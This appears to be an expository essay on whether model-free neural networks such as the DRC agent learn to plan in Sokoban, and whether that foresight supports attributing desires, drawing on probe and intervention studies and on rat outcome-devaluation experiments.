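# Planning learned by model-free neural networks, and whether it supports attributions of desire

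## Reinforcement learning with and without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some of these programs are neural networks, which are made of many simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted during training. Some neural networks trained this way appear to plan several moves ahead, although nobody gave them a description of how their environment works or a procedure for thinking through moves. This is puzzling because researchers have usually treated learning by trial and error alone as nearly the opposite of planning.

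The puzzle also matters outside engineering, because many accounts of desire in philosophy and psychology rely on a distinction between habit and foresight. An animal that wants water does what it expects to lead to water, whereas an animal acting from habit repeats whatever the situation has come to trigger. If a network can acquire foresight from a kind of training that was supposed to produce only habits, the distinction should be reexamined. However, a network could plan without representing the value of what it plans for. For example, it could work out a route to a place without any internal representation of how good it is to get there.

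### Rewards, values and models

Researchers call the learner an agent, and they call everything it interacts with its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as an arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent observes the state and acts, and the environment returns a number, the reward. A policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action, or into probabilities over actions. A neural network that computes this function is a policy network. The goal of training is to find a policy that yields as much reward as possible over the long run.

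The long run is what makes this hard. A good opening move in chess earns nothing when the player makes it, and the win comes forty moves later. Many methods therefore estimate the value of an action in a state, usually written Q, meaning the total reward that tends to follow from taking it. In a 2005 paper on how brains choose actions, Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, gave a compact definition for tasks where reward comes only at the end:

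Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the present state, a is the action, and s′ is a state that might come next. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that s′ follows when the agent takes a in s. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the "max" is the value of the best action a′ available in each. The value of a final state is the chance of reward there. So the value of an action is the average value of the states it might lead to, assuming the agent chooses the best action from then on.

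An agent can estimate this quantity in two ways. It can learn a transition model, T, which represents which state follows from each action in each state. If it also learns how much each outcome is worth, it can compute the values when it has to choose. Learning or choice that uses an explicit model in this way is model-based. Alternatively, the agent can keep a running estimate of how much reward each action has tended to bring. It stores this estimate, called a cached value, without any record of which outcome the reward came from. Learning that adjusts cached values, or the policy directly, from experienced rewards and without an explicit model is model-free.

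### An outcome loses its worth

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which leads to an outcome worth 10, and going right, which leads to an outcome worth 6. After long training, a model-free agent has stored those two values and goes left every time. Then the left outcome becomes worthless.

The model-free agent changes its stored value by the rule

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward it has just received and α, the learning rate, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what came and what the agent had stored. With α = 0.1, the first fruitless trip to the left gives 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9. Further trips bring the value to 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, and all this time left still looks better than right. The fifth trip brings it to 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9. Only then does left fall below right, and only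 on the sixth choice does the agent switch. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but no setting removes it, since the agent has to go left at least once and come away with nothing before the number can move.

Now take an agent with a model. It has stored that left leads to outcome A and right to outcome B, and it has stored separately that A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. Once the second record changes to show that A is worth 0, the agent computes 0 for left and 6 for right, and goes right on its very next choice. It never has to make a wasted trip. (It does need the news from somewhere. If the only way to discover that A had become worthless were to go left, the model-based agent would have to go left too.)

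An agent cannot use such news to update a cached value, even when the news is available. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) explains that a cached value is a sum of expected future rewards, and that the agent has not stored how the sum breaks down. A value of 10 might stand for one large reward or several small ones, so if a reward disappears, the agent cannot tell from the value how much to subtract.

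A model-free agent adjusts more slowly when the outcome is further away. Suppose a corridor separates the choice from the left outcome, so that reaching the outcome takes two moves, each with a stored value of 10. A standard model-free method updates the value of the first move, turning left, from the reward received on the way plus the value stored for the next move. On the first unrewarded trip, the next move still has a stored value of 10, so the value of turning left does not change, and only the value of the second move drops, to 9. On later trips, this lower value gradually reduces the value of turning left. With the same learning rate as before, the agent turns left fourteen times before the stored value of doing so falls below 6. For the agent with a model, the corridor adds one step to the calculation but no wasted trips.

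That calculation can take a lot of computation, while looking up a stored number takes almost none. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million different sequences of ten moves. Small errors in the model also lead to larger errors in its predictions the further ahead the agent plans.

### Habit and goal-directed action

Animal psychologists had made a very similar distinction well before 2005. In their usage, a habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome. Goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action causes and on the current value of that outcome. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters reduce the value of an outcome and check whether the action that used to produce it becomes less frequent at once, without relearning.

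Daw and colleagues proposed that the two distinctions are the same. On their account, habits are choices made from cached values, a system they associated with the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Goal-directed actions are choices made by tree search, which uses a model to chain together short-term predictions along branching sequences of possible events. They associated this system with the prefrontal cortex. The match explains why the devaluation test works. An animal relying on a cached value is like the agent that keeps going left, while an animal searching through a model is like the agent that switches.

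They also wanted to explain why a brain should have both systems. They proposed that each is more accurate in different conditions, and that the brain uses whichever system's estimate of an action's value is less uncertain. Early in training the model is more accurate, because a single new experience can change the computed value of every action that leads towards it, while cached values incorporate the same information slowly. After a lot of experience the cached values have settled, and they carry none of the error that builds up over a long calculation. In simulations with one action and one reward, cached values came to control a response some distance from the reward, while the model kept control of the response right next to it. On this view neither system is irrational. Both serve to obtain the same rewards, and a habit approximates the result of a full calculation with less computation.

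The proposal caught on. In 2018, *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman) described the match between model-free learning and habit, and between model-based learning and goal-directed action, as a central tenet of modern theory, though the idea has critics.

Kool and colleagues noted that an agent may keep its cached values in a look-up table or in a function approximator. The agent in the left-right example has a table, so it can only read off an entry. A neural network is a function approximator, and it computes its output, sometimes through many layers or many rounds. Model-free training rewards only the result, so the computation can include predictions about future states if they help. "Model-free" therefore describes how the network learned and leaves open how it selects a move. We can safely infer mere habit from model-free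 training when the agent uses a table, but for a large network we have to examine the computation itself.

### What counts as planning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly counted an agent as planning when it consults an explicit model to choose its actions. The standard example is MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and then runs a search procedure, which its designers wrote, on that model. This definition cannot help us find out whether a model-free network plans, because it rules out planning in such networks regardless of what happens inside them.

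Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, loosened the definition for this reason. They took a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they set three conditions for planning:

1. The agent forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

An agent must still predict what its actions would lead to, but it may do so by any means and needs no separate component identifiable as the model. Bush and colleagues argued that this definition of planning is close to those used in other fields. In classical artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and in neuroscience it means selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Their definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes programs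 that use a model during training to improve a policy that then acts without it.

The second condition excludes most of the cases that "by any means" might wrongly let in. For example, a network that always produced a single route by a fixed rule and then followed it would have a plan that guided its behaviour, but it would not be evaluating anything.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, drew a different distinction, between a plan and the process that produces it, partly because earlier work had credited networks of this design with planning without saying precisely what that meant. As before, a plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if it meets two conditions. First, given the network's current internal state and a situation the agent might meet later, a simple statistical model can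 predict with reasonable accuracy what the agent will do there. Second, changing the internal state changes the agent's later actions to match.

Search requires more than having a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A network might act on a plan without searching, for instance by starting with a rough route and repeatedly correcting it, never holding two routes at once.

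Applying the two sets of definitions to the same network can therefore produce descriptions that seem contradictory but are compatible. If a network drops a route because a wall blocks it, it has evaluated a plan by its predicted consequences, which partly meets the conditions of Bush and colleagues. But it has not searched, because it has not compared the values of several plans. The example also does not show that the network represents value, since it could discover that a route is blocked by representing only what is possible. Look-ahead, the use of represented future moves in choosing the present move, is a weaker notion than either planning or search. A network can look ahead without laying out a whole sequence of moves or weighing alternatives.

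### Sokoban

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent moves around a small grid containing walls and has to push boxes onto marked target squares. These studies use a version with an eight-by-eight playable area, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right. If it moves into a square that holds a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes.

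In Sokoban, the agent cannot pull boxes. To push a box out of a corner, it would have to stand where the wall is, so the box stays there permanently, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A box pushed flat against a long wall can only slide along it. In many games a player can undo a bad move with little delay, but a bad push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, and the agent may keep moving for another hundred steps without any sign that this has happened.

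The agent also gets little warning from the rewards that a push will make the level unsolvable. It receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Each step carries a small penalty, 0.01 in the setup of Bush and colleagues and 0.1 in that of Taufeeque and colleagues. A push that makes the level unsolvable usually brings no larger immediate penalty than a harmless one, and it may even earn a reward. Bush and colleagues built a set of levels in which this happens. A box sits next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns +1 immediately but seals the corridor, so the agent can never reach the other box or collect the +10. To finish the level, the agent has to push the near box out of the way, which earns nothing at the time.

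Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any puzzle a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method stays fast on every level as levels grow. Memorising solutions does not help an agent much, because researchers train it on about 900,000 computer-generated levels and test it on different ones.

All this makes Sokoban a good place to look for planning, but playing it well doesn't prove that a network plans. A network could learn many rules of thumb, such as never pushing a box into a corner that has no target, and these might let it avoid most traps without ever representing a future move. With enough of these rules, its play could be very hard to distinguish from that of a network that plans.

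### Probes and interventions

Researchers therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers that its units take on as it processes a board. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from those activations. For every square on the board, Bush and colleagues asked whether the agent would step onto it again before the level ended and, if so, in which direction it would be moving. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The team ran the agent through thousands of levels, recorded what it did, and trained the probe to predict those answers from earlier activations. They did the same for the direction in which a box would next leave each square.

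The probes have to be simple. Sokoban is deterministic, so if an agent always picks its top-rated move, its future follows from the present board, even if it acts on pure reflex. A powerful enough classifier could work out that future itself from the picture of the board, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the agent. The smallest probes in this study, with 160 weights in all, were too simple to do this. For each possible answer, they multiplied the 32 activations at a single square by 32 learned weights and added up the results, then chose the answer with the largest total.

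Bush and colleagues also trained probes of the same form on the raw board instead of the activations. They scored both kinds of probe with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a probe's answers of a given kind that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the agent never returns to most squares, so a probe could do well by answering "never" everywhere. The raw-board probe for the agent's movements did almost that, scoring 0.90 on "never" and zero on up, down and left. Any higher score from a probe on the activations must come from computation the network has already done.

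Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that an agent uses the information the probe detects, because information can be present in a system without affecting what it does. A car's exhaust pipe gets hotter as the engine works harder, but heating the pipe with a blowtorch won't make the car go faster. Similarly, activations might carry traces of the agent's future moves as a by-product of some other computation. Taufeeque and colleagues seem to have found such a case. Their probe for which box the agent would deal with next reached an F1 of 0.74, but when they altered the activations to change the probe's prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only about 5.5% of cases.

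Altering the activations in this way is an intervention, a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues took the weights that a probe uses to detect one answer, such as "never", and added them to the activations at a chosen square. If the network uses that information to choose its route, the agent should now avoid the square and take a different path, which the researchers can predict beforehand. They repeated the procedure with random lists of numbers of similar size, because almost any large enough disturbance will change a network's behaviour. When the probe's weights produce the predicted detour and the random numbers mostly do not, the best explanation is that the network was using the information the probe detected.

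A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out that a weak change may have no effect, while a strong one can make the agent move at random. They also noted that altering one square leaves contradictory information at all the others. The 5.5% could mean that the network makes little use of the information, or that the researchers changed only one of several places where the network stores it.

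## The animal experiments that tied desire to foresight

People explain behavior by desire too easily. They say that a hungry rat presses a lever because it wants the food pellet that drops, and they say just as readily that a sunflower turns because it wants the light. In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the ethologist Donald Griffin both urged scientists to use this vocabulary more freely for animals. *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language Within Comparative Psychology* (Heyes, 1987) examined their arguments, and in 1990 Heyes and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter test. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defended that test, arguing that nobody could credibly attribute beliefs and desires to animals as real states until scientists and philosophers had specified when such explanations are unacceptable.

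Bennett (1991) pointed out in *How to read minds in behavior* that belief and desire explain behaviour only in combination, so we can tell what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks. Watching a rat press a lever, however closely, does not show whether it wants the pellet and expects the lever to produce it, or expects nothing and presses because pressing has been rewarded in that box before. Outcome devaluation can distinguish the two. If the rat presses less once the pellet has lost its value, even though the lever looks the same and pressing it has had no new result, the rat must be responding to something it anticipates. This is why many psychologists and philosophers came to treat foresight as the mark of desire.

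### Spoiling the food away from the lever

Adams and Dickinson published the first experiment of this kind in 1981, and Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, for one group, the experimenters paired pellets eaten away from the lever with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A second group had the pellets and the illness at separate times, so these rats had no reason to connect the two. After several rounds, the paired group was eating fewer pellets than the unpaired group. When all the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the paired group also pressed it less.

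Illness had never followed a lever press, and the pellets had still been good when the rats last pressed. If training had only linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, that link should have been equally strong in both groups. To press less, the paired rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now disgusting.

The final test has to take place without food, because otherwise trial and error could produce the same result. A rat acting purely from habit would press a little less after each disgusting pellet, as the model-free agent cut back after each fruitless trip to the left. When no pellets arrive, both groups have the same experience at the lever and learn nothing there about how the pellets taste. Both eventually slow down because pressing no longer produces food, but any difference between them has to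 come from what they already knew.

Rescorla ruled out another explanation in the 1990s, that the illness had made the rats less interested in food of any kind or in the box where they had found it. He gave each rat two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One earned food pellets and the other a sucrose solution. He then paired only one of these foods with illness. When the rats could later use both the lever and the chain but received no food, they cut back on the action that had produced the food paired with illness, whereas a general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

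Rats in the devalued groups typically still press a little, even though they no longer care for the food. We would not expect this if their behaviour were purely habitual or purely goal-directed. Researchers usually conclude that both processes contribute to the same behaviour, so a test result reflects the balance between them.

### Overtraining

In 1982 Adams reported that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing for it after much longer training, even though they have turned against the food itself. The standard explanation is that repetition strengthens the connection between situation and response until it controls the behavior. Dickinson later suggested another reason. A rat that presses at a high, steady rate almost never finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it may no longer register that the food depends on pressing.

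The effect of overtraining is much less well established in humans. By 2018 only one published experiment had shown it, in which Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those trained for three days were less likely to reduce their pressing for that snack afterwards. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce the effect, including two attempts to repeat that experiment. In one of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants that it would receive no more shocks. Longer practice did not make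 them more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. Four laboratories later ran a preregistered experiment together and also found no statistical evidence that the amount of training mattered.

Perhaps 33 trials are too few to create a habit, or perhaps people who have just been told that a shock is disconnected think about it too explicitly to act out of habit. Either way, psychologists cannot assume that an action has become a habit just because someone has performed it many times.

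Researchers cannot safely infer from a failed devaluation test that an action is a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, pointed out that calling an action a habit because devaluation made no difference amounts to asserting a null result. A rat will also fail to adjust if it is confused, has forgotten which action earns which food, or cannot combine its knowledge with its preferences. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports a human case in which further tests showed that participants knew about outcomes, and that this knowledge could have controlled behaviour earlier researchers had taken to be habitual. Even in rats, some of the apparent effect of overtraining may have a source other than habit. In one series of experiments, overtrained rats failed to adjust to a loss of hunger because they had eaten the pellets so many times while hungry. When the experimenters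 let them eat more of the pellets while full, they did adjust.

### The belief and desire conditions

Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 two conditions for explaining an animal's action by what it wants. The belief condition requires evidence that the action depends on the animal knowing that the action causes the outcome. The desire condition requires evidence that the action also depends on the animal wanting that outcome. Devaluation tests the desire condition directly. It bears on the belief condition only if behaviour changes because the animal knows what its action produces, which experimenters can check separately by changing what the action causes.

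Animals can fail such a check. Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came within reach when they walked away. The chicks kept approaching. They seem to have been drawn to the bowl because the sight of it predicted food, a Pavlovian response like a dog salivating at a bell. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might have sustained a mistaken belief that approaching worked.

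Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and it pecked at the stimulus whenever the stimulus appeared. The experimenters then arranged that any peck would cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and gradually stopped. Once it stopped, the food returned and it started pecking again, completing two full cycles in 40 trials. A mistaken belief that pecking brings food cannot easily explain this, because the food that restored the pecking arrived on trials when the bird had not pecked, and so was evidence against that belief.

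Dickinson's later formulation, from 2016, combines the two conditions. An action is goal-directed if it results from the interaction of a representation of the causal relation between the action and its outcome with a representation of the outcome's current incentive value, or utility. They must also interact "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". The lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* match the first representation with what philosophers call a belief and the second with a desire. The interaction requirement matters because an animal could have both representations and still act for some unrelated reason.

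### Learning what an outcome is worth

Dickinson and several colleagues found that the connection between a rat's thirst and its desire for a drink is less direct than one might expect. Dickinson and Dawson trained rats while hungry and then made them thirsty. The rats favoured the action that had earned a sucrose solution over one that had earned dry pellets only if they had previously consumed both foods while thirsty. Balleine obtained a similar result with hunger in 1992. His rats learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full. When he later made them hungry, they pressed more only if he had first let them eat the food while hungry.

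Dickinson and Balleine called this process incentive learning. An animal learns how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state, and uses this stored evaluation to decide whether to act. Until it has had that experience, it acts on its old evaluation.

They found the same when they made rats ill after a single session in which the thirsty animals pressed a lever for sucrose. The rats pressed less in the later test only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime. On this account, illness leaves the rat disposed to find the taste disgusting, and the stored value falls only when the rat drinks the sucrose again and discovers this. The rats in the 1981 experiment had this opportunity without anyone planning it, because they ate pellets again at each pairing after the first.

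Rescorla's rats, however, changed their behaviour after one pairing with illness and no second taste. Balleine and colleagues thought the difference depended on how far an action is from the food. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the food, and illness reduced panel-pushing even in rats that had not tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing or pulling was the last thing a rat did before going to the food.

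To test this, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and half did the reverse. After a single session in which the sequence earned sucrose, eight rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately and eight were injected six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The two groups had worked at similar rates in that session, about 5.5 to 5.8 responses a minute for the first action and 6.5 to 6.9 for the second. The next day, in a test without sucrose, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ in the first action. In another experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and some then tasted the sucrose again. The additional taste reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

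An outcome's value seems to affect behaviour by two routes. Close to the food, a Pavlovian process responds to a change in value at once, while further from it the rat relies on the value it has learned by experience. The online essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* discusses an example of the immediate response. Rats had learned that a stick popping out of the wall meant a spray of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they avoided it. The experimenters then gave them an injection that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the stick appeared, the rats ran to it and gnawed it, although they had never tasted the salt while craving it.

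These rats had not learned any action that produced salt. They were responding to a signal, as the chicks did. A sudden change in behaviour when an outcome changes in value is therefore not enough to show goal-directed action. Incentive learning shows the opposite problem, since a rat that does act on what it expects may fail to change because its stored evaluation is out of date. Incentive learning also supports Dickinson's account in one way. If thirst directly made rats press harder, we would not need to suppose that they represent the value of a drink. But thirst has to work through something the rat has learned about the drink, which is some of the best evidence that this value is a representation of its own, separate from both bodily need and knowledge of the lever.

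### From the experiments to desire

If a rat presses a lever from habit, we can explain its behavior by the lever, the box and a history in which pressing there brought food. Mentioning what the rat wants now would add nothing, because it would press just as much if it had come to hate the food. A rat that passes the devaluation test presses less than the rats in the comparison group despite sharing their history at the lever, so that history can't explain the difference. We have to mention something that connects pressing with pellets, and something that registers how good the pellets are at present. Philosophers have traditionally given these roles to belief and desire, so the argument concludes that we should attribute a desire to the rat that passes the test and have no reason to attribute one to the rat that presses from habit.

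The argument is strong against the theory that all learned behaviour consists of responses triggered by situations. That theory predicts no difference between the groups in the 1981 experiment, but the groups differed. The rats also had to combine what they learned at the lever with what they learned elsewhere, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without some representation of the food.

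The experiments give weaker grounds for concluding that habitual actions lack desire. The rat has its habit because pressing used to bring food. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* includes an argument that a habitual action is therefore also directed to an outcome, since habits exist to bring about again what was rewarding before. But a habit is not sensitive to the outcome's present value. This implies an absence of desire only if a desire must track the present value of its object. The experiments cannot establish that assumption, because researchers used it to decide which experiments would count. By this standard, a smoker who reaches for a cigarette although he has stopped enjoying them might be acting without any desire for it, but many people would say that he wants it badly. Someone who ties desire to pleasure, or to the way rewards shape learning, will use a different standard.

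Allen and Bekoff raised the related objection that an animal might have beliefs and desires that affect its behaviour without leading it to do what would satisfy them. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that this could happen, but asked how anyone could then distinguish behaviour caused by a desire from behaviour caused by a state with no such content. Showing that the behaviour is useful to the animal would not be enough, because evolution can make a reflex useful. Their reply seems right as a rule about evidence. Heyes and Dickinson emphasised the practical value of their conditions over their logical force, and they allowed that an animal might fail the test because the experimenter had changed the wrong thing. Passing is therefore good evidence of a state that does much of what we expect of a desire, but an animal that fails may still have desires.

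The theoretical article *GOALIATH* suggests that even these two conditions carry unnecessary theory. But without the desire condition, we would lose the distinction between representing an outcome and valuing it, which matters in practice. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that learned two actions for two different foods, always in alternation, so that the rats earned the first food just before performing the second action. After the experimenters had stopped rewarding both actions and the rats had stopped performing them, the experimenters delivered the first food free. The rats responded with the second action, which had usually come next. Devaluing the free food did not weaken this effect. The food was acting as a cue, and a representation of the food could presumably do the same, whether or not the animal wanted it.

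What remains is a set of four requirements for attributing a desire on the basis of foresight. None of them is specific to animals, so researchers can also apply them to a neural network:

1. **A represented link from action to outcome.** The agent represents what its action will bring about. Hershberger's chicks seem to have lacked this, although they were plainly drawn to the food.
2. **A represented value of the outcome.** The agent represents how good the outcome is, in addition to representing that it will or could happen.
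3. **Action that depends on both.** Changing either representation changes what the agent does, in the direction that makes sense given the other. A value that has no effect on the choice of action does not count, and neither does a predicted outcome that only serves as a cue.
4. **A prompt change of action when the value changes.** Once the agent's own evaluation of the outcome has changed, its action changes without a further round of trying the action and being disappointed. The qualification about the agent's own evaluation comes from incentive learning: a thirsty rat that has never drunk sucrose while thirsty has not yet changed its evaluation, so its failure to press more does not count against it.

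## Behaviour that suggests planning in model-free agents

Before 2019, researchers who wanted a model-free agent to plan usually built the outline of a planning procedure into its network. Some networks contained a branching tree of possible moves, and others had a component that simulated the next few states. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, left this machinery out. They hypothesised that a network made of standard parts could learn its own planning procedure if it was large and flexible enough.

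Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, defining planning by what an agent can do rather than by what happens inside it. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to copy a planning program's choices, if it copies them almost perfectly. They proposed that an agent able to plan should handle unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute.

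### The DRC network

Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is built from a module called the ConvLSTM, which combines two common designs. The convolutional part applies the same small set of weights at every square of the board, reading that square and its eight neighbours. The LSTM part is a memory that lasts from one step to the next, with learned gates that control how much old content it keeps. A ConvLSTM therefore has a separate memory for each square.

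A DRC(D, N) stacks D of these modules and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Let f be one pass through the stack, i the encoded picture of the board, and s the memory left over from the previous move. DRC(3,3), the version in most of the experiments, then computes

s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

With three modules in the stack, this comes to nine layers of computation per move, and the new memory s′ carries over to the next move. Each layer mostly passes information from each square to its neighbours, although a shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board.

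The network has two outputs: probabilities over the possible moves, and a number v, which estimates the total future reward from the present state. During training, the weights that control the policy change in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

Here g is an estimate of the reward that followed the move, π(a) is the probability the policy gave the move, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that would make the move more likely. The rule makes a move more likely if it turned out better than v and less likely if it turned out worse. It has no term for predicting the next board, which is why this training counts as model-free. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 3%, so the 10 points for finishing a level thirty moves from now count as about 4.

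Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and six other networks on the standard Sokoban levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. The CNN and the ResNet are convolutional networks without memory, and the ResNet is the larger of the two.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | none | 14% | 96% |
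| CNN | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates future states with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a spatial layout | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | tree of possible moves | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | repeated value updates across the board | 12% | 56% |

These figures are strong evidence that a network can play Sokoban well without built-in planning machinery. They are weaker evidence that the DRC plans, because the ResNet came within three points of it. The ResNet computes every move from scratch, which is evidently enough for nearly all of the standard levels.

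The DRC and the ResNet differ more on harder levels. Guez and colleagues built a medium-difficulty set by generating new levels and keeping only those that a small DRC, with its memory reset before every move, failed to solve in ten attempts. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained both designs again for 2 billion steps, the DRC solved 99.3% of the standard levels and the ResNet solved 97.9%. On the medium levels, the DRC solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%.

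### New levels and small training sets

To test generalisation, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on sets of 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. They also gave levels with seven boxes to networks that had trained with four. The success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1). Other researchers had earlier found a 34% drop for I2A in the same kind of test.

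An agent could not have done this by memorising solutions, but it could have done it with good rules of thumb. For example, a rule against pushing boxes into corners works on any level with any number of boxes.

The claim about learning from little data is also limited, since it refers to the number of different levels, not the amount of practice. An episode lasts at most 120 steps, so an agent trained for a billion steps makes more than eight million attempts. Daw and colleagues expected a model to help most when an animal has had very little experience, a case these experiments do not test.

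It is also unclear which feature of the larger network produced the advantage. The larger network has about 300,000 more weights than DRC(1,1) and does about three times as much computation per move. Guez and colleagues tried to separate these factors by comparing different arrangements of nine layers. One module repeated nine times did worse than DRC(3,3). Nine different modules that each ran once learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good. When both networks trained on medium levels, the nine-module network did slightly better, at 94% against 91.5%. So a network can do well in Sokoban without running the same weights several times per move.

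### Thinking steps

Guez and colleagues next gave trained networks extra time by replacing up to ten of the agent's moves at the start of each level with an action that does nothing. The board and the weights stayed the same during these steps, so only the network's memory could change. On medium levels, the success rate of the DRC networks rose by about 5%. An LSTM without the spatial layout did not improve, so extra computation does not help every network with a memory.

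Later work has also found this effect. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 77% to 81%. This is a net gain, since the agent solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them. The success rate fell slightly beyond sixteen steps. Bush and colleagues tested their own DRC agent with up to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and confirmed that it benefits too.

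Extra thinking time helped most on levels where planning ahead should matter most. Levels that the agent could solve only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. On these levels, without the extra time, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one example, it started with the wrong box and then, while moving a second, blocked the path of a third. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that kept the path open.

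The effect of the thinking steps rules out the simplest habit-based account of the DRC, in which its move depends only on the current board. The board is the same before and after the thinking steps, so if that account were true, they could not have changed the agent's move. The agent must do some computation that continues over several steps and improves its choices.

However, the result does not show what that computation is. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the number of thinking steps a level required with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined before solving it. If the network searched in a similar way, the two numbers should rise together, but they were only weakly related. The network may search with a different rule for which positions to consider first, or it may not search at all.

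### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a loop, without touching a box, before making a push that it cannot undo. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and it gives the agent extra time to compute. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

Pacing is surprising because it reduces the agent's reward. Each step carries a penalty, and later rewards count for less. If a solution takes thirty moves, walking in a loop for six moves first reduces the discounted value of the finishing bonus from about 4.0 to 3.3. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) adds "thought actions", which leave the environment unchanged, to the standard mathematical model of a task, and shows that an optimal policy never selects them. An agent that already has the best move gains nothing by waiting. Pacing can raise the agent's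 expected reward only if its first choice is often poor and more computation improves it. On a level that a single push can ruin, even a modest improvement could make up for the 0.7 points lost by pacing.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the cycles do provide computation. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to read the network's plan for the direction in which each box would move. On hard levels, these plans were worse at the start of a cycle than at the same point in episodes without one, with an F1 of 51% against 68%. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them. Some of this difference may arise because the plans in cycles had more room to improve, since the comparison matched steps by how far into the level they came and not by the quality of the plan.

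A more direct test is to give the agent time in another way and see whether it stops pacing. Giving it six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles that the agent was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed for at least thirty steps the path it would otherwise have taken.

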